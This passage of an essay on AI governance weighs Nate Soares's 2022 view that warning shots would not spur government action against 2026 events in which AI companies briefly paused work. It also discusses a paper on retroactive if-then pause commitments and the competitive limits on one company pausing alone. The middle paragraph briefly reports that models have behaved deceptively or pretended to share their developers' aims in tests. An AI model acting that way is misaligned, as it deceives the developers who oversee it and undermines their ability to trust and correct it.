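Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted in 2022 that warnings would make much difference. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, he noted that the COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares expected governments to find it harder to agree to stop AI development, because AI has a large industry behind it, while fairly few people had an interest in continuing gain-of-function research.

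The events of 2026 count against a strong version of Soares's view. Two leading companies interrupted valuable work within weeks of an incident, with no law requiring it, and the head of one of them now asks for legislation that would slow his own company. But Soares was mainly concerned with whether governments would coordinate, and so far they have enacted little of what they have proposed. The pauses also changed the companies' schedules only by weeks, in a year when METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

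*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people in 2020 would have promised to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, so the paper argues that companies should pause now. This turns Aaronson's appeal to consistency into a policy. Its weakness is that nobody wrote down such a promise in 2020, so no document can settle the matter if a critic says that people then would have asked for stronger evidence than a model's behaviour in a test.

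A written trigger removes that excuse, but a company that stops can still lose ground to competitors. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. That helps explain why the companies have chosen steps that each could take alone without falling far behind. A longer halt would probably need a trigger that binds several companies, and someone other than those companies to decide when it has been met. On a much smaller scale, Anthropic's promise to extend its delay comes due in January, and outsiders can check whether the company keeps that promise only if it states which results would count as satisfactory.
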